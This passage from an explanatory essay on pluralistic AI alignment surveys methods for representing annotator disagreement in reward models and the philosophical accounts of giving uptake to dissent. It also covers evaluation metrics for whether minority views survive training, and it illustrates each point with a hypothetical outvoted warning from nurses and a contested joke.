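*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble, or set, of reward functions to represent disagreement. The method needs neither annotators' identities nor predefined groups. Training aims for pairwise calibration, which means that the share of reward functions scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. In Case B, four of five functions could score the joke above the neutral reply, and one could do the reverse. The developer then trains a separate policy on each function, which produces several models with different viewpoints.

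The paper's main results are mathematical. The number of functions needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average calibration error, so halving the error takes at most about twice as many functions. The paper also proves that a limited number of comparisons is enough to learn a calibrated ensemble, and that the ensemble remains nearly calibrated if developers leave out extreme outliers.

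The result about outliers makes the ensemble easier to build but does not help the nurses in Case A. If every reward function prefers the dangerous dose, the ensemble differs from the annotators by only 3 percentage points on that comparison. That error would be tiny when averaged over thousands of comparisons, most of which don't involve kidneys.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that each function represents a real group of people. Suppose 20 percent of annotators object to one joke and 20 percent object to another. An ensemble of five functions could match these votes with one function that marks both jokes as objectionable, or with two functions that each mark a different joke. Only one of these ensembles correctly shows whether the same people object to both jokes.

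In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) return to predicting a spread of scores, using a technique best known from image generators. Their system can represent any pattern of opinion, including several separate clusters. An existing language model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers. A small second network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that has been added to real ratings. Each run starts from different noise and can produce a different score, so 32 runs give a sample of possible scores.

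The same design can learn from pairwise comparisons. These contain no numerical ratings, so the researchers make up scores that put the preferred answer one point above the other, and they add the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The gap is the same for every pair, however strongly the annotators felt.

The version trained on ratings averaged 66.2 on five tests of reward models. Two other models, which the researchers say have the same training data and underlying language model, scored 62.3 and 64.1. These results use only the average of the 32 scores, so they don't show whether the spread of those scores was useful.

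The researchers also compared the sampled scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63.2 percent of the answers that some people rated low for helpfulness and others rated high, but also for 37.6 percent of the answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by no more than one point. The model therefore detects some real disagreement but often predicts it where people largely agree. Its predictions were less reliable for correctness than for helpfulness. On two of three measures, using the same fixed distribution for every answer matched people's correctness ratings more closely than the model did.

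Wang and colleagues also found practical uses for the spread. When the model could decline to judge the 30 percent of cases where it was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points on one set of correctness tests. When it had to choose an answer every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average score improved results by less than half a percentage point.

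The second approach would not be cautious enough for Case A. With the scores used earlier, the dangerous dose has an average of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.34, so its adjusted score is 0.80, which is still higher than the safer answer's 0.7. Even if the model perfectly reproduced the annotators' opinions, a sample of 32 scores would have a 38 percent chance of missing the nurses' view.

### What a finished model does with several views

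Even if a model correctly predicts that 20 percent of people will object to a joke, the developer still has to decide what the assistant should write. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three options. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, follow a perspective that someone has chosen, or give each answer as often as a particular population would.

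The first option is for a model to show the range of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. They define an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. They define an answer as correct if evidence conclusively verifies it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds agree with it.

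These definitions can give conflicting results in Case A. "The dose is safe" could count as correct because 97 percent of annotators support it, but the opposite answer could also count as correct if a dosing reference confirms that the dose is unsafe for kidney patients. The definitions don't specify which test takes priority. For medical questions, evidence should take priority, so the answer should include the nurses' warning even though only 3 percent of annotators support it.

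In Case B, this approach works well if a user asks whether the joke is offensive. The model can explain that many people find it harmless but some members of the religious community find it degrading. The approach works less well if the user asks for a joke, because describing people's opinions doesn't fulfill the request. Sorensen and colleagues note that the approach needs long answers. They also warn of false balance, where a poorly supported view appears equal to a well-supported one. A model could state how much support each view has, but language models at the time were poor at expressing degrees of certainty.

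Developers have several ways to produce such answers. One earlier system combined a general model with models trained on different communities, then used another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives. But someone still has to decide which perspectives are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and setting a minimum level of support. A 5 percent minimum would include the objectors in Case B and exclude the nurses in Case A, so whoever sets the minimum partly decides the outcome.

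**Following a chosen perspective.** A steerable model receives a prompt and a perspective, such as a religious tradition or a set of values, and should answer faithfully from that perspective. Poddar and colleagues' method is one way to do this, and it takes the perspective from the user's past choices. In Case B, a user could ask for humour that respects a particular religion. In Case A, steering would help only if a patient knew to ask for a kidney specialist's view, and a patient who knew that would probably already know to be careful.

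Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can turn into stereotypes. If a user mentions her religion and the assistant stops telling her jokes, it has assumed she agrees with the 20 objectors, although many members of her community may not. Asking her which kinds of jokes she dislikes would be more accurate than inferring it from her religion. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to allow, since few would want a model that can adopt any hateful view on request.

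A model can match a perspective's conclusions without following the values behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models meant to follow the policies of different organizations. In one area, models that scored very differently on following an organization's decision process were about equally accurate in their final decisions. A model could therefore avoid every joke that the objectors disliked in testing by avoiding certain words, then tell a new joke that makes the same insult in different words.

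**Matching the population.** A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this for simulating populations or trying out survey questions. For those purposes, if 20 percent of people object, as in Case B, 20 percent of the simulated responses should be objections. They point out that if the method is used more widely, a common opinion will appear often even if it is harmful, and that a general assistant has no obvious population to match.

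For Case A, matching the population means answering "safe" 97 percent of the time and "unsafe" 3 percent of the time. This preserves the nurses' share of the answers but does almost nothing for patients. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the dose, and 100 of them have kidney disease. On average, the model tells 97 of those 100 that the dose is safe. It also warns 27 of the 900 people who could take it safely. That makes 124 wrong answers, compared with 100 if the model had always answered "safe".

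The random answers do more harm than good because the 3 percent is the share of annotators who noticed the danger, not the chance that the dose is dangerous or the share of patients who should avoid it. Whether the dose is safe depends on the patient's kidneys, but the model gives its warnings without regard to them. An answer that gives the usual dose and warns people with kidney disease not to take it would be right for all 1,000. Writing that answer requires knowing why the nurses objected, which none of these methods records.

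## Responding to the reasons behind dissent

A nurse's reason helps patients only if someone reads it, checks it and acts on the result. The philosopher Helen Longino calls this uptake and has worked out what it requires in science. She argues that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, some of which have no evidence behind them. People who all share an assumption rarely notice it. In her view, the only check on such assumptions is critical discussion, both within a community and with people outside it. In Case A, the 97 annotators all assume that one dose is safe for everybody.

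### Longino's four norms

King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, quote the four conditions that Longino set in 2002 for criticism to be effective:

1. Venues: the community has publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Uptake: the community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs and procedures change over time in response to criticism.
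3. Public standards: people judge claims and criticisms by standards that everyone can see, and they can criticise the standards too.
4. Tempered equality: arguments succeed on their merits and not through the power of whoever makes them, and the community treats every member as able to contribute.

An annotation project that collects only verdicts fails at the first condition, because annotators have nowhere to criticise an answer or the guideline.

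The fourth condition requires including every relevant perspective. King and colleagues explain that Longino distinguishes this kind of equality, which inquiry needs, from political equality, which gives every perspective the same chance of inclusion. A small random panel gives nurses a fair chance of selection but usually includes none. Longino would want a nurse on the panel whenever the question is about doses.

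Equality is "tempered" because not every view deserves the same attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), critics can lose their equal standing if they don't engage with the replies they receive. Longino's example is creationists who present their claims as science but treat their core belief as immune to challenge. Uptake therefore places duties on critics as well as on the people they criticize.

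Longino's test is whether beliefs and procedures change over time. A developer can rightly reject a particular complaint and still pass, but one that answers each complaint courteously and never changes anything would fail. An outsider can judge this only from a record of many objections and what became of them.

### How uptake differs from aggregation

| | Aggregation | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Votes, rankings or ratings | Verdicts together with the reasons for them |
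| Whether numbers decide | Yes, through a fixed rule | No; one sound objection can outweigh 97 approvals |
| What comes out | A label, a score or a policy | A changed label, rule or model, or a reasoned reply |
| How it fails | It treats shared ignorance as agreement and outvotes people who know more | Reviewers dismiss good reasons, or accept bad ones that sound convincing |

The philosopher Miriam Solomon defends aggregation. She judges a community's rationality by how views are distributed across it, not by how its members argue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her account, a community shouldn't abandon a theory that explains something no other theory explains, even if individuals hold that theory for poor reasons. In Case A, this principle would protect the nurses' judgment because it accounts for harm to kidney patients and the majority's judgment doesn't.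 But someone would first have to notice this advantage, and the votes alone don't show it.

The first of Fazelpour and Fleisher's four reasons to value disagreement as a source of knowledge is that people with different backgrounds bring different information and methods, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Members of mixed groups also expect to disagree, so they prepare better and share more of what they know, while members of uniform groups tend to overestimate how much they have in common and keep their doubts to themselves. The second reason is the knowledge that standpoint theory attributes to people who have resisted oppression together.

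Their third reason is that arguing brings more evidence into the open, because someone who contradicts a colleague owes her a justification and can expect one back. Each side also examines the other's case more closely than its own and looks for evidence to support its own view, a habit that misleads individuals but can help a group. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups that disagreed did better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

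The fourth reason is that disagreement is evidence about reliability. A developer who learns that well-informed people dispute a set of labels should place less trust in a model trained on them. The reasons people give for their verdicts also matter. If five people reach the same verdict for different reasons, their agreement is stronger evidence than if all five relied on the same web page.

Fazelpour and Fleisher conclude that neither recruiting a more varied group nor improving the counting rule can recover the benefits of interaction. Their criticism extends to methods that look for agreement across groups. However, much of their evidence comes from teams and scientific communities, and it is unclear how well it applies to contractors who spend a minute or two on each item.

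More discussion isn't always better either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kevin Zollman's network models of research communities. A community was most likely to settle on the right hypothesis when researchers heard only from two neighbours. When everyone heard from everyone, it sometimes settled early on the wrong one. Later work found that this effect disappears in larger communities or when one hypothesis is clearly better. The effect is therefore a weak basis for policy, but it gives developers some reason to collect annotators' judgments separately before having them exchange reasons.

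### Rough consensus among internet engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a rule for handling objections that closely resembles uptake. Its working groups are supposed to decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote, which means they must address every objection but need not accommodate it (Resnick, 2014, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*).

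The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than who supports it. The first question separates people who would merely have preferred something else from people who see a serious fault. The group then examines the fault and may change the proposal or persuade the objector that the problem is minor. Sometimes everyone agrees that the fault is real, but most of the group thinks fixing it isn't worthwhile. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees, provided that the group has weighed the point and given the objector a reasoned explanation.

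Resnick illustrates the rule with a hundred people who support a new protocol and a few who warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, the group has no consensus, no matter how many people say the protocol document is ready. The group may dismiss the warning, but only after considering it.

In the reverse case, five experts have discussed an alternative algorithm and explained why they prefer the established one. A supporter of the alternative then recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to post messages in favour of it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets none. She may still declare rough consensus for the established algorithm. Coordinated voting, which can corrupt an annotation project, achieves little here because the recruits have no argument to add.

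Agreement doesn't count if objectors still see a serious fault but are too tired to keep arguing. It also doesn't count if two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, which leaves two faults instead of one. A group also has to address a substantive point after the person who raised it has left, which matters for annotation because contractors finish a batch and leave. If the three nurses never log in again, the developer still has to investigate their point about the kidneys.

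The chair has to judge whether the group really considered the objection and whether the result meets the project's technical requirements. Objectors can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid reason to do so.

Resnick also admits that many IETF practices don't follow these principles and that chairs often slip into counting heads, so his document describes an ideal that a large volunteer organisation holds and partly practises. It doesn't measure whether rough consensus produces better standards than voting would.

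### Case A as a procedure

In Case A, a developer could apply the same approach in six steps.

1. Record the reason. The annotation form includes a comment field, and the nurses write that the dose endangers people with kidney disease. A reviewer combines their comments into one open issue. From here on, it doesn't matter that there were three of them.
2. Check it. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the vote compares the claim with a dosing reference. She finds that the dose is safe for most adults and too high for people with kidney disease.
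3. Correct the label. The answer changes from "approved" to "unsafe without a kidney warning". Training on comparisons also needs a better answer to prefer, so the pharmacist writes one that gives the usual dose and the exception.
4. Revise the guideline. The old version told annotators to check that the dose was correct. The new one tells them to check that the answer names any condition that changes the dose. This also covers liver disease and pregnancy, which the nurses didn't mention.
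5. Relabel similar items. The developer searches the dataset for answers about drugs with such exceptions and sends them to people with clinical training.
6. Reply to the dissenters. The nurses learn what changed. If the pharmacist had rejected their claim, the reply would give her evidence and a way to appeal, in case her reference is out of date.

The fifth step shows how the reason for an objection can reveal errors that votes miss. Suppose that 300 other answers in the dataset leave out a necessary kidney warning, that three annotators judged each one, and that 3 percent of annotators would notice the problem. On average, about 26 of the 300 answers would have drawn any objection, and fewer than one would have drawn objections from a majority. A search based on the nurses' reason can also find the other 274. Correcting all 300 consistently also gives a reward model a pattern to learn,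 whereas correcting a single label among thousands may have almost no effect.

The 97 should hear about the new guideline too. Otherwise they will go on approving the same kind of answer in the next batch.

### What changes when no fact settles the matter

The developer can't look up whether the joke in Case B is acceptable, but it is still worth finding out why the 20 objected, because their reasons show what sort of disagreement this is. King and colleagues warn of "misidentified dissent", in which people form opposing camps before anyone has asked what divides them. They distinguish disputes about facts, conflicts of interest or taste, and clashes between worldviews whose holders accept different kinds of evidence. They also describe "unsettled dissent", in which sincere and informed people share the same standards of evidence but draw different conclusions.

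The objection in Case B could be any of these:

| What the 20 might say | Kind of disagreement | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The punchline repeats an old slur | Fact | Check the phrase's history and show it to the 80 |
| We dislike jokes about our religion | Taste | Look for an accommodation, such as telling such jokes only on request |
| Our scripture forbids joking about sacred things | Worldview | Explain that the assistant serves people who don't accept that authority, and look for a compromise |
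| The joke mocks believers and not just a custom | Unsettled dissent | Have both sides argue about what the joke means, and decide afterwards |

In the first row, the procedure from Case A works almost unchanged, and many of the 80 may change their minds. In the last row, both sides agree that the assistant shouldn't demean people for their religion, but they disagree about whether this joke does. King and colleagues think such disputes can last a long time even when both sides are careful and honest. Discussion can still show exactly where people disagree.

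The 20 may also differ in which of these answers they give, and one person may give two. King and colleagues describe their types as idealised and note that a dispute can turn out to be of a different type than it first appeared. They mention religious or scientific language that hides ordinary interests, and lone dissenters who have found an error in the accepted view.

When people still disagree after explaining their reasons, somebody has to decide. An IETF chair can ask whether a design meets the technical requirements. The nearest equivalent for a joke is the developer's written specification, but the objectors may think the specification is wrong. Under Longino's third norm, they can say so. The developer could then reasonably hold a vote, as long as it answers the objections first. The record might keep the 80 to 20 split as its label, because neither group made a mistake. The developer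 would then tell the losing side which considerations counted for more, but couldn't honestly say that they had misjudged the joke.

### What researchers and developers have tried

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that a divided group would endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups, to discuss questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system worked as follows:

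1. Each member of a group of four or five wrote a short opinion.
2. The language model read the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's own opinion.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions, and the system chose the candidate with the highest total. The main version used the average.
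5. Members rated the chosen statement for quality and agreement on seven-point scales.

More than 70 percent of the time, participants preferred these statements to those of models that had only received instructions, and more than 65 percent of the time they preferred them to the best opinion written by a person. The researchers also secretly built some statements from only part of a group, and the members they left out were more likely to dissent from the result.

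This last finding shows that the statements depended on what people wrote. It doesn't show uptake, because an ordinary average would also move away from anyone left out of it. The fourth step is aggregation. Choosing statements for the group's average or for its least satisfied member made no reliable difference to either average or minimum agreement.

One of the paper's examples shows how a model's statement can include a dissenter's reason without responding to it. Two people were broadly content with current speed limits, while a third wanted lower limits because fast driving increases pollution and deaths. The model's statement called current limits appropriate and asked for better enforcement and more education about the effects of fast driving, including pollution. The model turned an argument for lower limits into an argument for education, and no one explained why pollution was not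 a good enough reason to lower the limits.

The Habermas Machine, a later system from the same line of research, added a round of criticism. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants. Group members wrote opinions, ranked the model's draft statements and critiqued the winning draft. The model then used the critiques to write revised versions. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the researchers found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The critique round gives objectors a venue and lets their reasons change the text, which is a large part of uptake. But the system still selects among the revisions by combined rankings, and objectors whose points are left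 out get no explanation.

Moral graphs record the values behind people's opinions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a language model interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, including one about abortion. The model asked what each person would pay attention to in making such a choice and wrote up the answer as a value. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser in that situation, and these judgments formed the links in the graph. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly even though no one had named them as experts. That would help the nurses in Case A. However, the method still aggregates votes to decide which value is wiser.

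Developers have also asked the public about their written specifications. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers built a constitution from statements with wide support across opinion groups and trained a model on it. People could add statements but couldn't reply to someone else's, so the exercise consisted almost entirely of aggregating votes. A rule about kidney patients that few people understood would not have received enough votes to be included.

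OpenAI came closer to uptake in August 2025, when it compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its own specification, the Model Spec. Where the two differed, OpenAI's staff drafted possible changes, adopted some, postponed or rejected others, and published an explanation. That gives the public a reasoned reply to the main disagreements. But the staff chose which differences to pursue and judged their own proposals, and a view that only a few participants held had little chance of becoming a proposal.

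### Cost, eloquence and power

Examining reasons takes much longer than counting votes. Annotators in MultiPref conflicted on 39 percent of comparisons. At that rate, a project with 10,000 comparisons would need 325 hours of review if each dispute took five minutes. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their study, or roughly £14 per participant, and none of that paid for checking whether anyone's argument was sound.

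A developer can reduce the work by reviewing the reasons for dissent rather than each dispute. If annotators leave 500 comments saying that answers are too long, one decision about length deals with them all. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diversity to add little on routine tasks and most on tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on experience that few people have. They also suggest exposing annotators to opposing views only where this is likely to help, and collecting written justifications even when annotators never meet. Reviewers could therefore start with medical, legal and security questions and with comments that allege serious harm. A short comment field adds little work and gives reviewers the reasons they need to sort.

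People who write well have an advantage when reasons matter. A nurse who explains how failing kidneys clear a drug will be more persuasive than one who writes "too much, dangerous", even though both are right. A vote avoids this problem because it counts everyone equally, however well they write. King and colleagues also doubt that equality in inquiry can be separated from social equality, because people who lack status may not get a serious hearing even when the rules grant them one.

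The IETF requires a group to address an objection even if the person raising it argues poorly, which suggests a partial remedy. A reviewer can ask the annotator to mark the words that worry her, restate her objection as strongly as possible, and ask whether the restatement is right. Checking with her is especially important if a language model writes the restatement, given what happened to the argument about speed limits. For Case B, the developer could follow Fazelpour and Fleisher's advice to work with leaders, experts and advocacy groups from the affected community, who have already put the problem into words. They may have their own agendas, so the developer should still hear from ordinary members of the community.

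The most serious difficulty is that developers judge their own critics. A company that has already trained a model on the old labels has a financial reason to find the nurses' evidence unconvincing. An IETF chair faces a similar temptation, but participants can read the discussion and appeal the chair's decision. Annotators are usually contractors who can't see one another's comments and depend on the company for more work. On Coyne's account, the company may overrule annotators at will if they merely stand in for its designers, but not if it claims they supply evidence or decide with independent authority.

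Several safeguards would make unjustified dismissals of objections easier to detect. An outside specialist could rule on factual claims without knowing what a correction would cost. The developer could publish a log of objections, decisions and reasons, with private details removed, so that outsiders could see whether criticism leads to changes. Someone who did not make the original decision could hear appeals. The developer would still control the model.

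### Harmful dissent

Longino holds that a community should actively cultivate dissenting voices, which raises the question of whether it must cultivate racist ones. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks considers the example of hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial disparities by innate biological differences. Philosophers usually reply that racist scientists have ignored strong criticism of their work and so have forfeited their standing under the uptake norm.

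Hicks objects that this reply is hard to apply, because judging whether hereditarians have answered their critics takes specialist knowledge of long technical debates, and hereditarians claim that their opponents refuse to engage. More importantly, Hicks thinks it gives the wrong reason for marginalising the research. Most people who oppose racist science do so because it is unjust and dangerous, and they would still oppose it if the researchers replied politely to every criticism. Hicks argues that such research denies people's standing as equals and supplies material to violent movements, and that these are sufficient grounds for marginalising it.

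Hicks proposes a higher burden of proof for such research, not a ban. Funders and journals would demand stronger grounds for supporting it, in proportion to the harm it could foreseeably cause. Suppose a few annotators object to an answer because it treats two racial groups as equally able. Under the six-step procedure, a reviewer would check the claim, reject it and reply. On Hicks's view, the developer would also have no duty to recruit more people who think this way, and would need unusually strong evidence before reopening the question.

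Hicks accepts that this gives up neutrality between values. A developer could therefore describe any inconvenient critics as harmful and raise the burden for them. Tying the burden to foreseeable harm to other people limits this somewhat, since neither the nurses' warning nor the religious community's complaint about a joke endangers anyone. But the developer still decides what counts as harm, so the safeguards against judging one's own critics matter here too.

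Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a "non-negotiable floor" for AI systems, made up of standards that public preference cannot override. Competence is the goal, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. People can disagree about anything above the floor, from forms of address to the balance between growth and conservation, and systems should adapt to those differences. To show why a floor is needed, they cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, a belief that a model would pass on if it faithfully represented its users.

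Kazeev and Phan contrast their floor of standards with a 2025 proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which everyone with a stake in a system negotiates the standards it should follow. Both sides reject the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences. Kazeev and Phan object that if some negotiators hold values below the floor, the negotiation may end up endorsing those values. Defenders of negotiation can answer that somebody has to write the floor, and that people who had no part in writing it have less reason to accept it. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of their floor belongs to a particular tradition, but they reply that each of its standards can be judged against something outside public opinion, such as reality in the case of accuracy.

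That is an advantage in Case A, where the dosing reference outranks the 97, but it helps less with the problem Hicks describes. A joke can degrade a religious community without stating a falsehood or breaking a law, so it could easily pass the floor. Even the example of physical punishment is less clear than it looks. Kazeev and Phan point to evidence that it harms children's development, but they also say that where people dispute which outcome a system should aim for, the choice is a legitimate matter of values. Someone who values obedience above a child's wellbeing is disputing which outcome to aim for. Ruling out cruelty or contempt requires a moral commitment to people's equal standing, which their four standards don't include.

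The two proposals also overlap. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its rationale and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Their floor therefore needs a venue for criticism and someone who responds to it. It also needs both to correct ordinary factual errors. A rule requiring accurate answers would not have caught the incorrect dose in Case A, because the developer and 97 of its 100 annotators believed the answer was accurate until the nurses explained why it wasn't.

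## Testing whether minority views survive training

A developer who has corrected the dose in Case A, or kept the 80 to 20 split in Case B, still has to check how the trained model behaves. Developers usually ask people to judge the model's answers, then report the share approved. A model that always satisfies 80 percent of people and never satisfies the other 20 percent scores 80 percent. A model that satisfies everyone four times out of five gets the same score, but only this second model ever satisfies the 20 objectors.

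Averages can hide errors that cancel out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. Eighty percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second support option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions correctly predicts 50 percent support overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

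### Results for each group

Reporting each group's result separately exposes both problems, but results for small groups are uncertain. If 10 of 20 members of the religious community approve of a new answer, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole community runs from about 27 to 73 percent. If three out of three nurses approve, it runs from 29 to 100 percent. Developers therefore need to recruit extra testers from small groups. These should not be the people who supplied the training judgments, because a model may have learned their habits.

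Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting how many people each result is based on. They also suggest including questions where groups agree, since a model that relies on stereotypes may invent differences between them.

Group results miss any group the developer didn't think to count. If the developer in Case A broke the results down by age, sex and religion, the dangerous dose would probably score well in every category. A group's result is also an average, so it can hide a minority within the group.

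Some developers report only the worst group's result, which is what max-min training tries to raise. This reveals when a model serves one group poorly to benefit the rest, but a model can score well by serving everyone equally badly. Chance also lowers the figure. If a model truly satisfies 80 percent of people in each of ten groups, and 20 people from each group test it, the worst group's observed result will average only about 66 percent. More groups would lower it further, so two models' results are comparable only if the groups and the number of testers in each are the same.

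### Matching how people answer

Another approach uses total variation distance to compare how often the model and people give each answer. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people choose three answers 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, while the model gives them 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. In Case A, a model that never gave the nurses' answer would have a distance of just 0.03.

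Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers use to limit drift during training, can detect this omission. Measured from people's answers to the model's, it becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that someone chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common alternative, stays finite because it compares both distributions with their midpoint. In the three-answer example, it is about 0.04 out of a possible 0.69. A developer who uses it should check separately for missing answers. This check takes many samples, about 100 for a 95 percent chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 3 percent of the time.

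Even a perfect match may do little for the minority, because in Case B the model would tell the joke to most of the objectors who ask.

Calibration tests whether a model's predictions match how divided people are. If the model predicts that 20 percent of people will object to each joke in a set, about 20 percent should object on average. Developers need to test this on contested items. Suppose nobody objects to nine items in ten, and 20 percent of people object to the tenth. A model that never predicts objections is off by only 2 percentage points on average, but by 20 on the contested items.

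A calibrated model may still be uninformative. Suppose 40 percent of people object to half the jokes and nobody objects to the rest. A model that predicts 20 percent for every joke is calibrated overall but doesn't identify the offensive ones. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its prediction and each person's judgment (1 for an objection, 0 for none), is 0.16. Lower is better, and a model that predicts the right share for each joke scores 0.12. Neither calibration nor the Brier score measures whether a model tells the offensive jokes anyway.

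Test sets for such predictions need many judgments of the same item. DICES, a 2023 dataset on the safety of conversational AI, contains ratings from people of varied backgrounds, but its items were not chosen specifically to divide them. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for divisive cases when building *PLURIHARMS*. They generated 62,612 prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected 150, most of them borderline. The same 100 people in the United States rated how harmful each of the 150 was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

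The researchers gave language models one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had them predict that person's ratings of the other 50. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 19.5 points. Its error rose to 25.6 points when it received the group's average ratings instead, and random guesses were off by 38.6 points. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. This supports the earlier point that group membership is a poor substitute for asking people.

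The benchmark's average error can still hide large errors on a small minority's ratings. A model that missed 97 people's ratings by 18 points and the other three people's by 68 would also score 19.5. PluriHarms also collects ratings of prompts, not of a model's answers to them, so a model could predict every rating correctly and still answer in ways that the minority finds harmful.

### Covering the views people hold

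Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in a model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of views in the answer that people actually hold. If people hold five views and an answer presents six, including four of those five, its coverage is 80 percent and its validity is 67 percent. Without validity, a model could score well by listing every opinion it can produce.

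Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a coverage test called OvertonBench around people's own sense of whether an answer represents them. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions about politics and personal values. The test works as follows:

1. Each person answers three questions in their own words.
2. They rate how well eight models' answers represent their view, from 1 to 5.
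3. They vote on at least ten other people's statements, and an algorithm groups people who vote alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
4. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4.
5. The model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covers.

After adjusting for differences between questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42, and only the lowest, Gemma 3-27B, differed significantly from the average. The score was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The ranking also depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored three newer models, including GPT-5.1, but used an AI judge instead of human ratings.

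The standard score counts all viewpoints equally, while a second version weights each by how many people hold it. On a question about gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of 13 viewpoints, for a standard score of 0.15. Its weighted score was 0.82, because most participants held one of those two. A developer who used only the weighted score could easily overlook the 11 viewpoints the model left out.

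Some of those 11 viewpoints may not be real minority positions. About 60 people answered each question, and the published shares imply that each of the 11 belonged to a single person. Whether the model covered such a viewpoint depended on that person's one rating, and their unusual votes could reflect carelessness. The standard score therefore counts a viewpoint that may come from careless voting as much as one held by dozens of people, while the weighted score gives almost no weight to either careless votes or rare views. Reliably measuring coverage of a 3 percent view would require many more people per question.

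*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises the score because it always rises when a model adds perspectives, even though adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less, and longer answers are harder to read. A model can also mention a view without acting on it. In Case A, the answer could recommend the dangerous dose and add that some nurses advise caution, and the nurses might reasonably say that the answer represents their view.

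The level of detail a test measures matters too. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews written by people and by models. Gemini 2.5, when told to play different personas, covered 98 percent of the topics people raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives people expressed on those topics. In Case B, a model could mention religion, humour and offence without explaining that the punchline repeats a slur.

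Models may also drop views when they know what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that coverage fell once the model knew the user's belief. A test that uses only neutral questions could therefore overstate how often real users encounter minority views.

### Testing the reward model and the policy

Developers can test the reward model, the trained policy or both. Testing the reward model takes less work, because they can check its scores against human comparisons they have already collected. But a reward model that predicts Case B's 80 to 20 split exactly will pass this test, even though strong optimization can produce a policy that almost never gives the neutral reply.

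A reward model may also represent disagreement that never reaches the policy. Wang and colleagues' reward model predicts a spread of scores, but for ordinary training their method averages samples from that spread into a single number. The policy they trained this way scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, compared with 73.6 for the better of two policies trained with other reward models. The higher score suggests the answers improved, but it doesn't show whether they served people with minority views.

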